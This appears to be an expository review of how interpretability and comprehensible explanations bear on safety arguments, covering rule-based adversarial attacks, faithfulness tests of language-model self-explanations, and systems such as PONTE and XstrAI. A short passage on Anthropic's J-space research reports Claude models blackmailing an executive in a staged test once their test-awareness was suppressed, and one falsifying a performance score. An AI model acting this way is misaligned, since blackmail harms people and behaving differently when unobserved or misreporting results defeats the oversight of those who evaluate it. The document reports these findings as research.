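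A rule can be broken even when the detector is right. The probe may have misclassified a chair leg as a human leg, or the rule may rest on a false assumption about anatomy. Schwalbe and colleagues also note that the method, like all testing on data, can miss problems that do not appear in the test images.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed deliberately creating rule violations. They started from the adversarial attack, a tiny change to an input, often invisible to people, that makes a network's output wrong. One rule might be that a red octagonal sign is a stop sign. An ordinary attack succeeds as soon as the network no longer classifies the sign as a stop sign, perhaps because it no longer detects the colour red. In that case the rule still holds, because its condition is no longer met. A rule-based attack has to remove the "stop sign" output while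 the probes for "red" and "octagonal" still respond.

A rule can also expose errors that an ordinary attack overlooks. For example, if the rule is that every stop sign is octagonal, an attack on it might find an image that the network still correctly labels as a stop sign even though the network's octagon probe no longer detects an octagon. Dankworth and Schwalbe proved that adding a condition about concepts never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. They expected networks to learn more efficiently from the resulting examples but had not yet tested this.

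Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) reported the experiments in a longer paper, also called *Attack logics, not outputs*. They trained five kinds of image network on handwritten digits and on traffic signs. They also made a biased set of traffic signs by pasting a small coloured rectangle into the images of each class, so that a network could learn the rectangles instead of the signs. Then they retrained the networks on original images mixed with images altered by either a standard attack or a rule-based one.

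| Network, trained on the biased signs | Score after standard retraining | Score after rule-based retraining |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect score is 1. Three networks improved slightly, but the gain for ResNet-8 was smaller than the usual variation between its training runs. As a control, the researchers retrained the networks on images altered to obey the rules more closely, which brought little or no gain over standard retraining. This suggests that the improvement came from breaking the rules and not just from altering the images. Rule-based retraining usually protected less against the standard attack than standard retraining did. On attacked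 images from the biased set, the vision transformer scored 0.676 after rule-based retraining, compared with 0.885 after standard retraining.

The researchers also tried the method on a language model that looks for security flaws in code. Rule-based retraining raised its F1 score from 0.569 to 0.587, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while standard retraining lowered it to 0.423.

The most useful result for a safety case may be that a low count of rule violations can be misleading. A rule of the form "if a, then b" holds whenever a is false, so a network that never detects an arm can never break a rule about arms. Dankworth and colleagues found that a network could comply well with the rules while basing its decisions on the rectangles, so they did not use compliance as their main measure. The average truth values in the 2022 experiments, all above 0.97, need the same caution,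 because the rule holds automatically wherever the probes find no body part.

Suppose the gearbox company reports that its network follows the rule "if a bearing is worn, issue a warning" 99% of the time. It should also report how often the network detects wear in bearings that mechanics have found to be worn, and how many warnings change when the developer removes the information about wear. Without those figures, safety experts can't rule out that the network hardly ever detects wear.

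### A safety argument for the gearbox network

The company now wants to replace its monthly inspections with inspections after a warning. It claims that this is acceptably safe for the gearbox types in its records, with the present lubricants and with shafts running at 20 to 30 turns per second. A short safety argument for this claim could have four lines:

1. The network warns of at least 99% of dangerous failures a week or more in advance.
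2. Its warnings depend on signs of damage, and not on clues such as the factory or an extra sensor.
3. If conditions move outside the stated setting, a monitor detects this and the plant resumes monthly inspections.
4. Analysts understand the warnings and stop the right gearbox in time.

| Line | Can an explanation support it? | Test data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Records of failures that the developer did not use in training |
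| 2 | Yes, through interpretability: interventions can show which concepts the warnings depend on | Records from a factory left out of training |
| 3 | Partly, through interpretability: rule checks can reveal readings that contradict one another | Trials with loosened sensors, other lubricants and other shaft speeds |
| 4 | Yes, through comprehensibility: a clear message can name the part and the reason | Trials in which analysts respond to correct and incorrect warnings |

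The first line needs more data than the company may expect. Even if the network detects all 40 failures in a test, the result rules out only miss rates above about 7% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Ruling out a miss rate above 1% requires 299 failures with no misses, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. At 40 failures a year, collecting that many would take more than seven years. Until then, the company could keep inspecting every gearbox, perhaps less often, or make a weaker claim.

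The argument also has to stay true after approval. McDermid and colleagues suggest using explanations of individual predictions to keep a safety case up to date. If explanations of recent warnings increasingly point to one sensor, the engineer should check the second line again before another accident happens.

### Whether explanations add anything to thorough testing

A sceptic could object that only the first line protects anyone, because missed failures injure workers whether or not the network's internal steps are strange. If the network detected 99.9% of failures in a long and realistic trial, its reasons would hardly seem to matter. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A network could also compute everything in sensible mechanical terms and still miss failures because a threshold is slightly too high.

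The sceptic could add that tests can reveal much of what explanations reveal. In the ventilator example, a hospital could change the gender in each patient's record and count how many predictions changed, without using DeepLIFT. The gearbox company could detect reliance on the factory by testing the network at a new one. Explanations can also do harm. McDermid and colleagues warn that people place unjustified trust in a system if its explanations seem more rigorous or complete than they are, and even accurate explanations can lead readers to conclusions that the explanations do not support.

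This argument is strong when failures are frequent and conditions hardly change. A company with thousands of identical car wash pumps could learn nearly everything it needs from its failure records.

Testing is weaker where conditions change, because testers can only try conditions they have thought of or happened to record. Suppose all the recorded failures occurred at 25 shaft turns per second, and the network detected every one. An engineer who knows that the network relies on a vibration peak at 90 hertz, and that the peak from a pitted ring moves when the shaft speeds up, can predict that the network will miss the damage at 30 turns per second. The engineer can make this prediction before any gearbox has failed at that speed, then order a test to confirm it. Similarly, a doctor who knows how aspirin affects blood clotting can foresee the danger of combining it with another blood-thinning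 drug, even if no trial has included both.

McDermid and colleagues expect explanations to become more important in safety assurance, because there is no agreed best way to verify machine learning and its assurance is unlikely to become as rigorous as that of conventional software. But an explanation cannot guarantee safety in unforeseen conditions any more than a test can, because the developer has to establish what a unit detects by running the network on data, and the answer may no longer hold with a new lubricant. The advantage of an explanation is that it can help someone foresee a few of these conditions in time to test them.

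Explanations are also better grounds for refusing approval than for granting it. If an experiment confirms that warnings depend on the factory, the second line of the argument is false, and the company has to change the network or restrict its use. If the developer finds no such dependence, the network may be sound, or the developer may have missed the problem.

### Aviation guidance, vehicle standards and EU law

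EASA's guidance on AI separates explanations by audience. The second issue of its concept paper (March 2024) covers "development and post-ops" explainability in the chapter on AI assurance and "operational" explainability in the chapter on human factors. The first kind is for developers, approvers and investigators. It is closer to interpretability, because they have to find out how the system produced its results. A faithful account of that need not use a pilot's or mechanic's terms.

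Operational explainability requires comprehensibility. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues at Airbus, quotes EASA's definition, which calls for giving end users "understandable, reliable and relevant information" at a suitable level of detail and at the right time. The paper gives the example of a system that suggests diverting a flight to Bordeaux, Toulouse or Agen. A pilot asks why Bordeaux is better than Toulouse and is told that it would save fuel. An answer such as "the system was designed to make this recommendation" could be true but would be useless to the pilot. The fuel answer is easy to understand, but an approver would still have to check that this was why the system recommended Bordeaux over Toulouse.

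The distinction may matter more as aircraft become more automated. EASA's highest level of AI covers systems that operate with little or no real-time human intervention. If there is no operator to read an explanation during the flight, safety would depend more on approval beforehand and investigation afterwards.

EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and opened it for ten weeks of comments. In November 2025, it had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and these are not yet final either. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as planning a second proposal to connect these specifications with existing aviation rules.

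Standards for road vehicles also mix several properties. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, say that the functional safety standard ISO 26262 requires software components in safety-critical systems to be accessible, which is a form of transparency. They add that the draft ISO/TR 4804 explicitly required machine learning components to be explainable. That requirement could involve either criterion, especially because Schwalbe and Finzel define both differently and expect a "comprehensible" system to also be interactive.

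ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the risk that errors or inadequate outputs from an AI component will make a road vehicle behave unsafely. Its main concern is behaviour, so neither criterion is an end in itself. A manufacturer could use interpretability to look for the causes of inadequate outputs, but would still need test results to show that the vehicle behaves safely.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act mainly require comprehensibility. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Neither article requires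 a model's internal steps to correspond to concepts in its domain. A company might therefore give its analysts clear instructions and understandable warnings while the network still relied on the factory. The company would have to discover that flaw by other means.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Aircraft and cars have their own approval rules, so the two articles affect them indirectly, through measures such as EASA's proposed specifications. A network that only schedules gearbox repairs in a factory would probably not count as high-risk, but one used as a safety component in a public water supply could.

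## Language models that explain their own predictions

Suppose the gearbox company replaces its network with a language model. The model reads a summary of the sensor data and the technicians' notes, then answers "failure" or "no failure". Anyone can ask it to explain its answer. It can write one sentence for the maintenance analyst and a page for the developer, and it can reword either until the reader understands.

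That makes comprehensibility much easier to achieve, but it does nothing for interpretability. The model could write the same sentence about a worn bearing whether its answer depended on the vibration readings or on the factory's name at the top of the notes. How much the text can reveal depends on how the model came to write it:

- For an after-the-fact reason, the model answers "failure" and then states why.
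- For written reasoning, often called chain of thought, the model writes out steps and then answers.
- For a rewording, another method such as SHAP explains a prediction, usually by a different model, and the language model turns the result into prose.

After-the-fact reasons and written reasoning are both self-explanations, because the same model produces the prediction and the explanation. Written reasoning can influence the answer because the model processes that text before answering, whereas an after-the-fact reason cannot. But *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) points out that the model still has the original input as well. Its answer may therefore depend on the factory even when its written reasoning discusses vibration.

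Some systems rule this out by passing the text to a separate predictor that never receives the input, so the predictor's only information about the input comes from the text. It remains unknown why the first component wrote that text.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

A developer can test a model's explanation of its own prediction by planting a clue in the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a model answers "no failure" for 100 gearboxes. The developer adds the line "The previous inspector expects this gearbox to fail" to each set of notes and runs the model again. This time 40 answers change to "failure", but only 10 of those explanations mention the inspector. The other 30 cite vibration, heat or age, although none of these has changed.

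The developer needs a control before calling all 30 explanations unfaithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, stress that a language model can give different answers to identical inputs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. So the developer also tries an irrelevant line, such as "The previous inspector works on Tuesdays". If that changes 6 answers, perhaps 6 of the 40 changes had nothing to do with the inspector's opinion. At least about 24 of the 30 explanations would still have left out something that affected the answer.

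A more common test deletes the words that an explanation cites. If a model's explanation for predicting failure is "grinding noise", the developer removes that phrase and checks whether the prediction changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues think such tests are unsuitable for language models. A model may still predict a positive or negative opinion after researchers have removed every word that expresses one, because it can rely on what it learned in training. The altered text may also be so odd that the model refuses to answer.

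An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, it can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, since the model did not need the cited words. But the model may have used those words the first time and guessed the same answer the second time.

The developer could instead ask for a claim they could test by rerunning the model, such as "I would have answered 'no failure' if vibration had stayed below 6 millimetres per second." Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, cite a 2025 study in which Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change that would reverse their predictions. The models often changed more than necessary, or proposed a change that did not reverse the prediction. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Mayne and others, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which reports that self-explanations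 help predict a model's behaviour. Both findings could be right, since an explanation may help people predict the model's answers in new cases and still be wrong about exactly where an answer changes.

A developer can also test a model's written reasoning by changing a step, for example from "the bearing is worn" to "the bearing is sound", and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, that step probably did not matter. If the answer changes, the step influenced it, but the text may still leave out other influences.

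Herrewijnen and colleagues give further reasons to doubt these explanations. Asking a model for an explanation can change the prediction it makes. Models also tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which can make their reasons more welcome but no more accurate. The most basic objection, which Herrewijnen and colleagues take from Sarkar, is that a model has no access to the processes that generate its output, and writes an explanation the same way it writes an answer.

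### Internal states that a model can name

Recent experiments on Anthropic's Claude models suggest that this last objection is too sweeping. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activations that a model is ready to put into words. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, has four steps:

1. Take the activations h in one layer of the model, at one position in a text.
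2. Calculate how a small change in h would alter the final layer's activations, at that position and all later ones. The result is a table of rates of change called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over positions and 1,000 different prompts to get a single matrix J, so that effects peculiar to one prompt mostly cancel out.
4. Multiply h by J and apply the model's usual output step, which gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score.

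In symbols,

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the activations, W converts them into one number per token, and softmax turns those numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that h would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activation patterns they find this way the J-space.

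Unlike a concept probe, the lens needs no labelled examples. But in its basic form it can only name concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it could find "bearing" but not "pitted outer ring". Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers replaced one of these patterns with another. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. The lens showed "soccer", and after they replaced that pattern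 with "rugby", Claude named rugby.

So some of a model's reports depend on the internal state they describe. If Claude had explained its answer about legs by saying that spiders spin webs, the swap would support that explanation. But naming a sport is much simpler than explaining a prediction, and a report can depend on a pattern that does not guide the model's other output. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered French when asked to name the language, but it wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

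Anthropic estimates that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of Claude's internal activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout a text, Claude lost almost all of its multi-step reasoning, but it still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Predicting "failure" or "no failure" is also classification, so a model might make that prediction mostly through processing it cannot put into words, then explain it using concepts it can express.

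A model's explanation may also omit things the model could put into words. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario that gave it a motive and an opportunity to blackmail an executive. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the unaltered scenario, but sometimes did after the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being tested. An explanation of its good behaviour that mentioned only ethics would have left out one of the causes.

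It is less certain that these words reveal a model's intentions. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score in a test, the lens showed "manipulation". The word could have been part of a plan to deceive, or the model may have been classifying what the text described. All of these results come from the company that makes the models, although it has released the code so that others can try the method on open models.

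### Who uses accounts of internal components

A developer can act on a finding about the J-space by changing the training and checking whether the pattern disappears, but the maintenance analyst cannot. Calderon and Reichart found a similar divide in the research literature. They used a language model to select about 2,000 papers on explaining language-processing models from more than 14,000 and to classify the methods. In a check of 100 papers, its classifications were correct more than 90% of the time.

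Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, 15.2% of those in language-processing research studied how internal components work, compared with 2.6% in other fields, such as medicine and the social sciences. Natural-language explanations were more common outside language processing (48.7%) than within it (30.8%). All these papers count as interpretability research under Calderon and Reichart's definition, which covers any method that extracts insights into how a system works.

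They give two reasons for the divide. People outside the field care more about how inputs lead to outputs, whereas developers can modify components they understand, for example to correct a stored fact. Convenience also contributes, since asking a model to explain itself takes one sentence and no programming. The counts therefore measure what researchers use, which may differ from what they need.

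Neuroscientists are an exception among non-developers. They used probes in 64% of their papers to compare a model's internal representations with brain activity. Safety experts may be another exception. Calderon and Reichart expect regulators to prefer tests that work on any model without access to its internals, and such tests suit a regulator comparing error rates between groups of people. But the engineer who had to foresee missed warnings at a new shaft speed needed to know what the network detected.

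### Whether a doubtful explanation can still help

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations can be highly plausible and questionably faithful, yet still "actionable", meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. But they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to withdraw most of the claim. They respond by treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to assess, instead of a report on the model. How well this works depends on what the reader can check.

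A language model's explanation of its own prediction works best for the analyst. Suppose the model writes, "Failure is likely. The notes mention grinding at the output shaft, and vibration has risen for nine days." The analyst can read the notes, look at the vibration record and send a mechanic to listen for grinding. If the bearing is worn, repairing it is right even if the model actually based its prediction on the factory's name.

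The same text is dangerous when nobody has time to check it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was wrong. They also note that technical language may convince non-experts even when a specialist would spot a mistake in it, so the trainee analyst is at more risk than the former mechanic.

Analysts often want to know what would change a prediction, and here a self-explanation gives them little to hold on to. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate this with an invented clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. One version of the clinic uses a score:

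score = 1.0 × abnormal heart tracing + 1.0 × raised troponin + 0.5 × age over 65 − 1.0 × clear non-cardiac cause.

Each item is 0 or 1, and a patient with a score of at least 2 goes to the cardiologist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5. When the blood test shows raised troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, the score rises to 2.5, and everyone in the clinic can see that the test result led to the referral. In the other version, a doctor asks a chatbot what would happen if only the troponin result were normal, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

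Pafla and colleagues wrote the chatbot's lines themselves, so the example doesn't show how often real models give such evasive answers. The clinic could also rerun the chatbot with only the troponin result changed, several times to allow for random variation. The staff would then learn reliably how that result affects the chatbot's answer for this patient, but they would have to repeat the test for the next one.

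A self-explanation gives a developer hypotheses with little effort. The developer should investigate if the explanation mentions the factory, but the factory may have influenced the prediction even if the explanation omits it. The flaws a developer most needs to find are the ones the explanation leaves out. A developer who retrains the model based on its stated reasons, without first confirming them through an intervention or a planted clue, might try to correct a flaw the model never had.

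The argument is weakest for safety experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that self-explanations could help with audits and accountability after an autonomous system has acted, but they concede that high-stakes systems need stronger guarantees. An approver could not use the model's own explanations to show that its warnings depend on signs of damage. An accident investigator could use a saved explanation to show what the analyst had read before postponing a repair. But the explanation would be poor evidence of why the model gave its estimate, and asking the model again after the accident might produce a different reason.

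Herrewijnen and colleagues propose comparing people's decisions with and without self-explanations, including how often people wrongly override the model, but they have not run such an experiment. Until someone does, it is reasonable to guess that these explanations help the analyst act, but doubtful that they help the other two.

### Rewording an explanation from another method

Herrewijnen and colleagues also see a safer job for language models, which is to translate faithful but technical explanations for readers who could not use them otherwise. The predictive model can then be of any kind, and the language model has a source to which a program can compare its text. Vineis and colleagues built such a system, PONTE, and tested it on neural networks that predict diabetes and loan defaults. It works as follows:

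1. SHAP produces its list of feature contributions, and a second method, DiCE, finds changes to the input that would alter the prediction.
2. Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe the style the reader wants: how technical, how wordy, how deep in its analysis, and how focused on what to do next. They start from a typical profile, such as "patient" or "clinician".
3. A language model writes the explanation from the SHAP and DiCE results, with a tag on every figure. It can also draw on a library of approved documents, such as medical papers.
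4. A program compares the tagged figures with the source and checks that the text mentions every feature that DiCE changed. Another language model scores the style.
5. If a check fails, the writer gets a description of the problem and tries again, up to ten times.
6. The reader comments on the result, and a language model converts the comment into changes to the four numbers.

Each adjustment is small. If a reader with a technicality setting of 0.5 complains that the text is far too technical, the language model might return −1 for that setting. PONTE multiplies this by 0.2 and adds the result to the old setting, giving 0.3.

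Vineis and colleagues compared PONTE with a single attempt by the same language models on 100 cases per combination. The table shows the share of texts that passed each check, first for the single attempt and then for PONTE.

| Task and language model | Correct figures | All changed features mentioned | Intended style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi-k2.5 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
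| Diabetes, GPT-OSS-20b | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.39 → 0.94 |
| Loans, Kimi-k2.5 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.99 |
| Loans, GPT-OSS-20b | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.86 → 0.99 |

High scores are to be expected, because the system rewrites any text that fails the same checks used to measure success. The scores do show that a few attempts are usually enough. The more useful finding may be that the language models rarely got figures wrong on the first attempt but often left a feature out.

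The figures are also the easiest part to check. A sentence such as "the high glucose level damaged the patient's nerves" contains no tagged number, so the comparison with SHAP would not catch it. The approved library should make false medical statements less likely, but as with Doran and colleagues' proposed reasoning engine, a true statement about the domain may have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. PONTE also depends on the SHAP and DiCE results being reliable. If SHAP misrepresents the model, PONTE's explanation will repeat the error.

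In a survey, 17 people played roles such as patient or bank officer and judged the style of the texts. Their judgements matched the intended settings fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. They were best at recognising how technical a text was and worst at judging its depth. Most agreed that the texts were clear and useful, but the four participants from economics and finance were less satisfied than the nine computer scientists. The survey did not test whether readers understood the predictions.

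### A text for patients that drifts from its source

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system in which three language-model agents produce explanations of a prediction for clinicians, patients and data scientists. The explanations for all three audiences are based on the same fixed record of the case, which contains the prediction, the SHAP values, the meaning of each feature and a list of claims the text must not make. The first agent plans what to tell the reader, the second writes the text, and the third reviews it for agreement with the record, faithfulness to SHAP, overclaiming, unsafe advice and suitability for the reader. A rejected text goes back for at most two revisions.

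The reviewer can catch serious errors. One draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons the model had predicted a stroke. Both had lowered the estimate, so the reviewer sent the draft back.

Musicco and colleagues tested the system on 208 cases from two random forests (models that combine many decision trees), one for diabetes and one for stroke. They used another language model to extract the claims from each text, then scored how well the claims agreed with SHAP, with 1 meaning full agreement. The table compares XstrAI with a single prompt that told the same writing model, Qwen, who the reader was.

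| Audience | Direction of each feature's effect: single prompt | Direction: XstrAI | Order of importance: single prompt | Order: XstrAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Data scientist | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Patient | 0.992 | 0.698 | 0.961 | 0.789 |

XstrAI's texts for patients were much further from the source than the others, partly by design. The system leaves raw values out of these texts and moves features that patients can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.6 places, while features such as age move down. Musicco and colleagues consider this a legitimate adaptation. But a patient who reads about body mass index first may well conclude that it influenced the prediction most, when age did.

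Reordering does not explain the lower score for direction. The texts may have stated some effects too vaguely for the extraction to recognise, or reversed them. A second, rule-based extraction gave both systems less than 0.4 for patients, but it often misses directions expressed in everyday language, so it cannot show which of these happened. Either way, the drift is greatest in the texts for patients, who are least able to notice it.

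Other language models nevertheless rated these texts highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 matched every XstrAI text to its intended audience. In a ranking of 14 versions, they put XstrAI first for patients and clinicians and third for data scientists, although their rankings of the clinicians' texts varied widely. These results are weak evidence that people would understand the predictions better, because language-model judges in the circuit experiment had also favoured explanations that brought no detectable gain in learning. By a standard readability formula, XstrAI's texts for patients require about 12 years of schooling, which is high for texts meant for everyone.

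Fifteen people, five for each audience, rated the XstrAI texts on a five-point scale. The "patients" were people without medical or technical training. They gave an average of 4.2 to the statement that they understood the factors influencing the prediction, and clinicians gave 4.7. Readers could agree with that statement just as readily if they had learned the wrong direction of a factor's effect from a clear sentence. Testers could check for this by asking each reader whether body mass index had raised or lowered the estimate and comparing the answers with the SHAP values.
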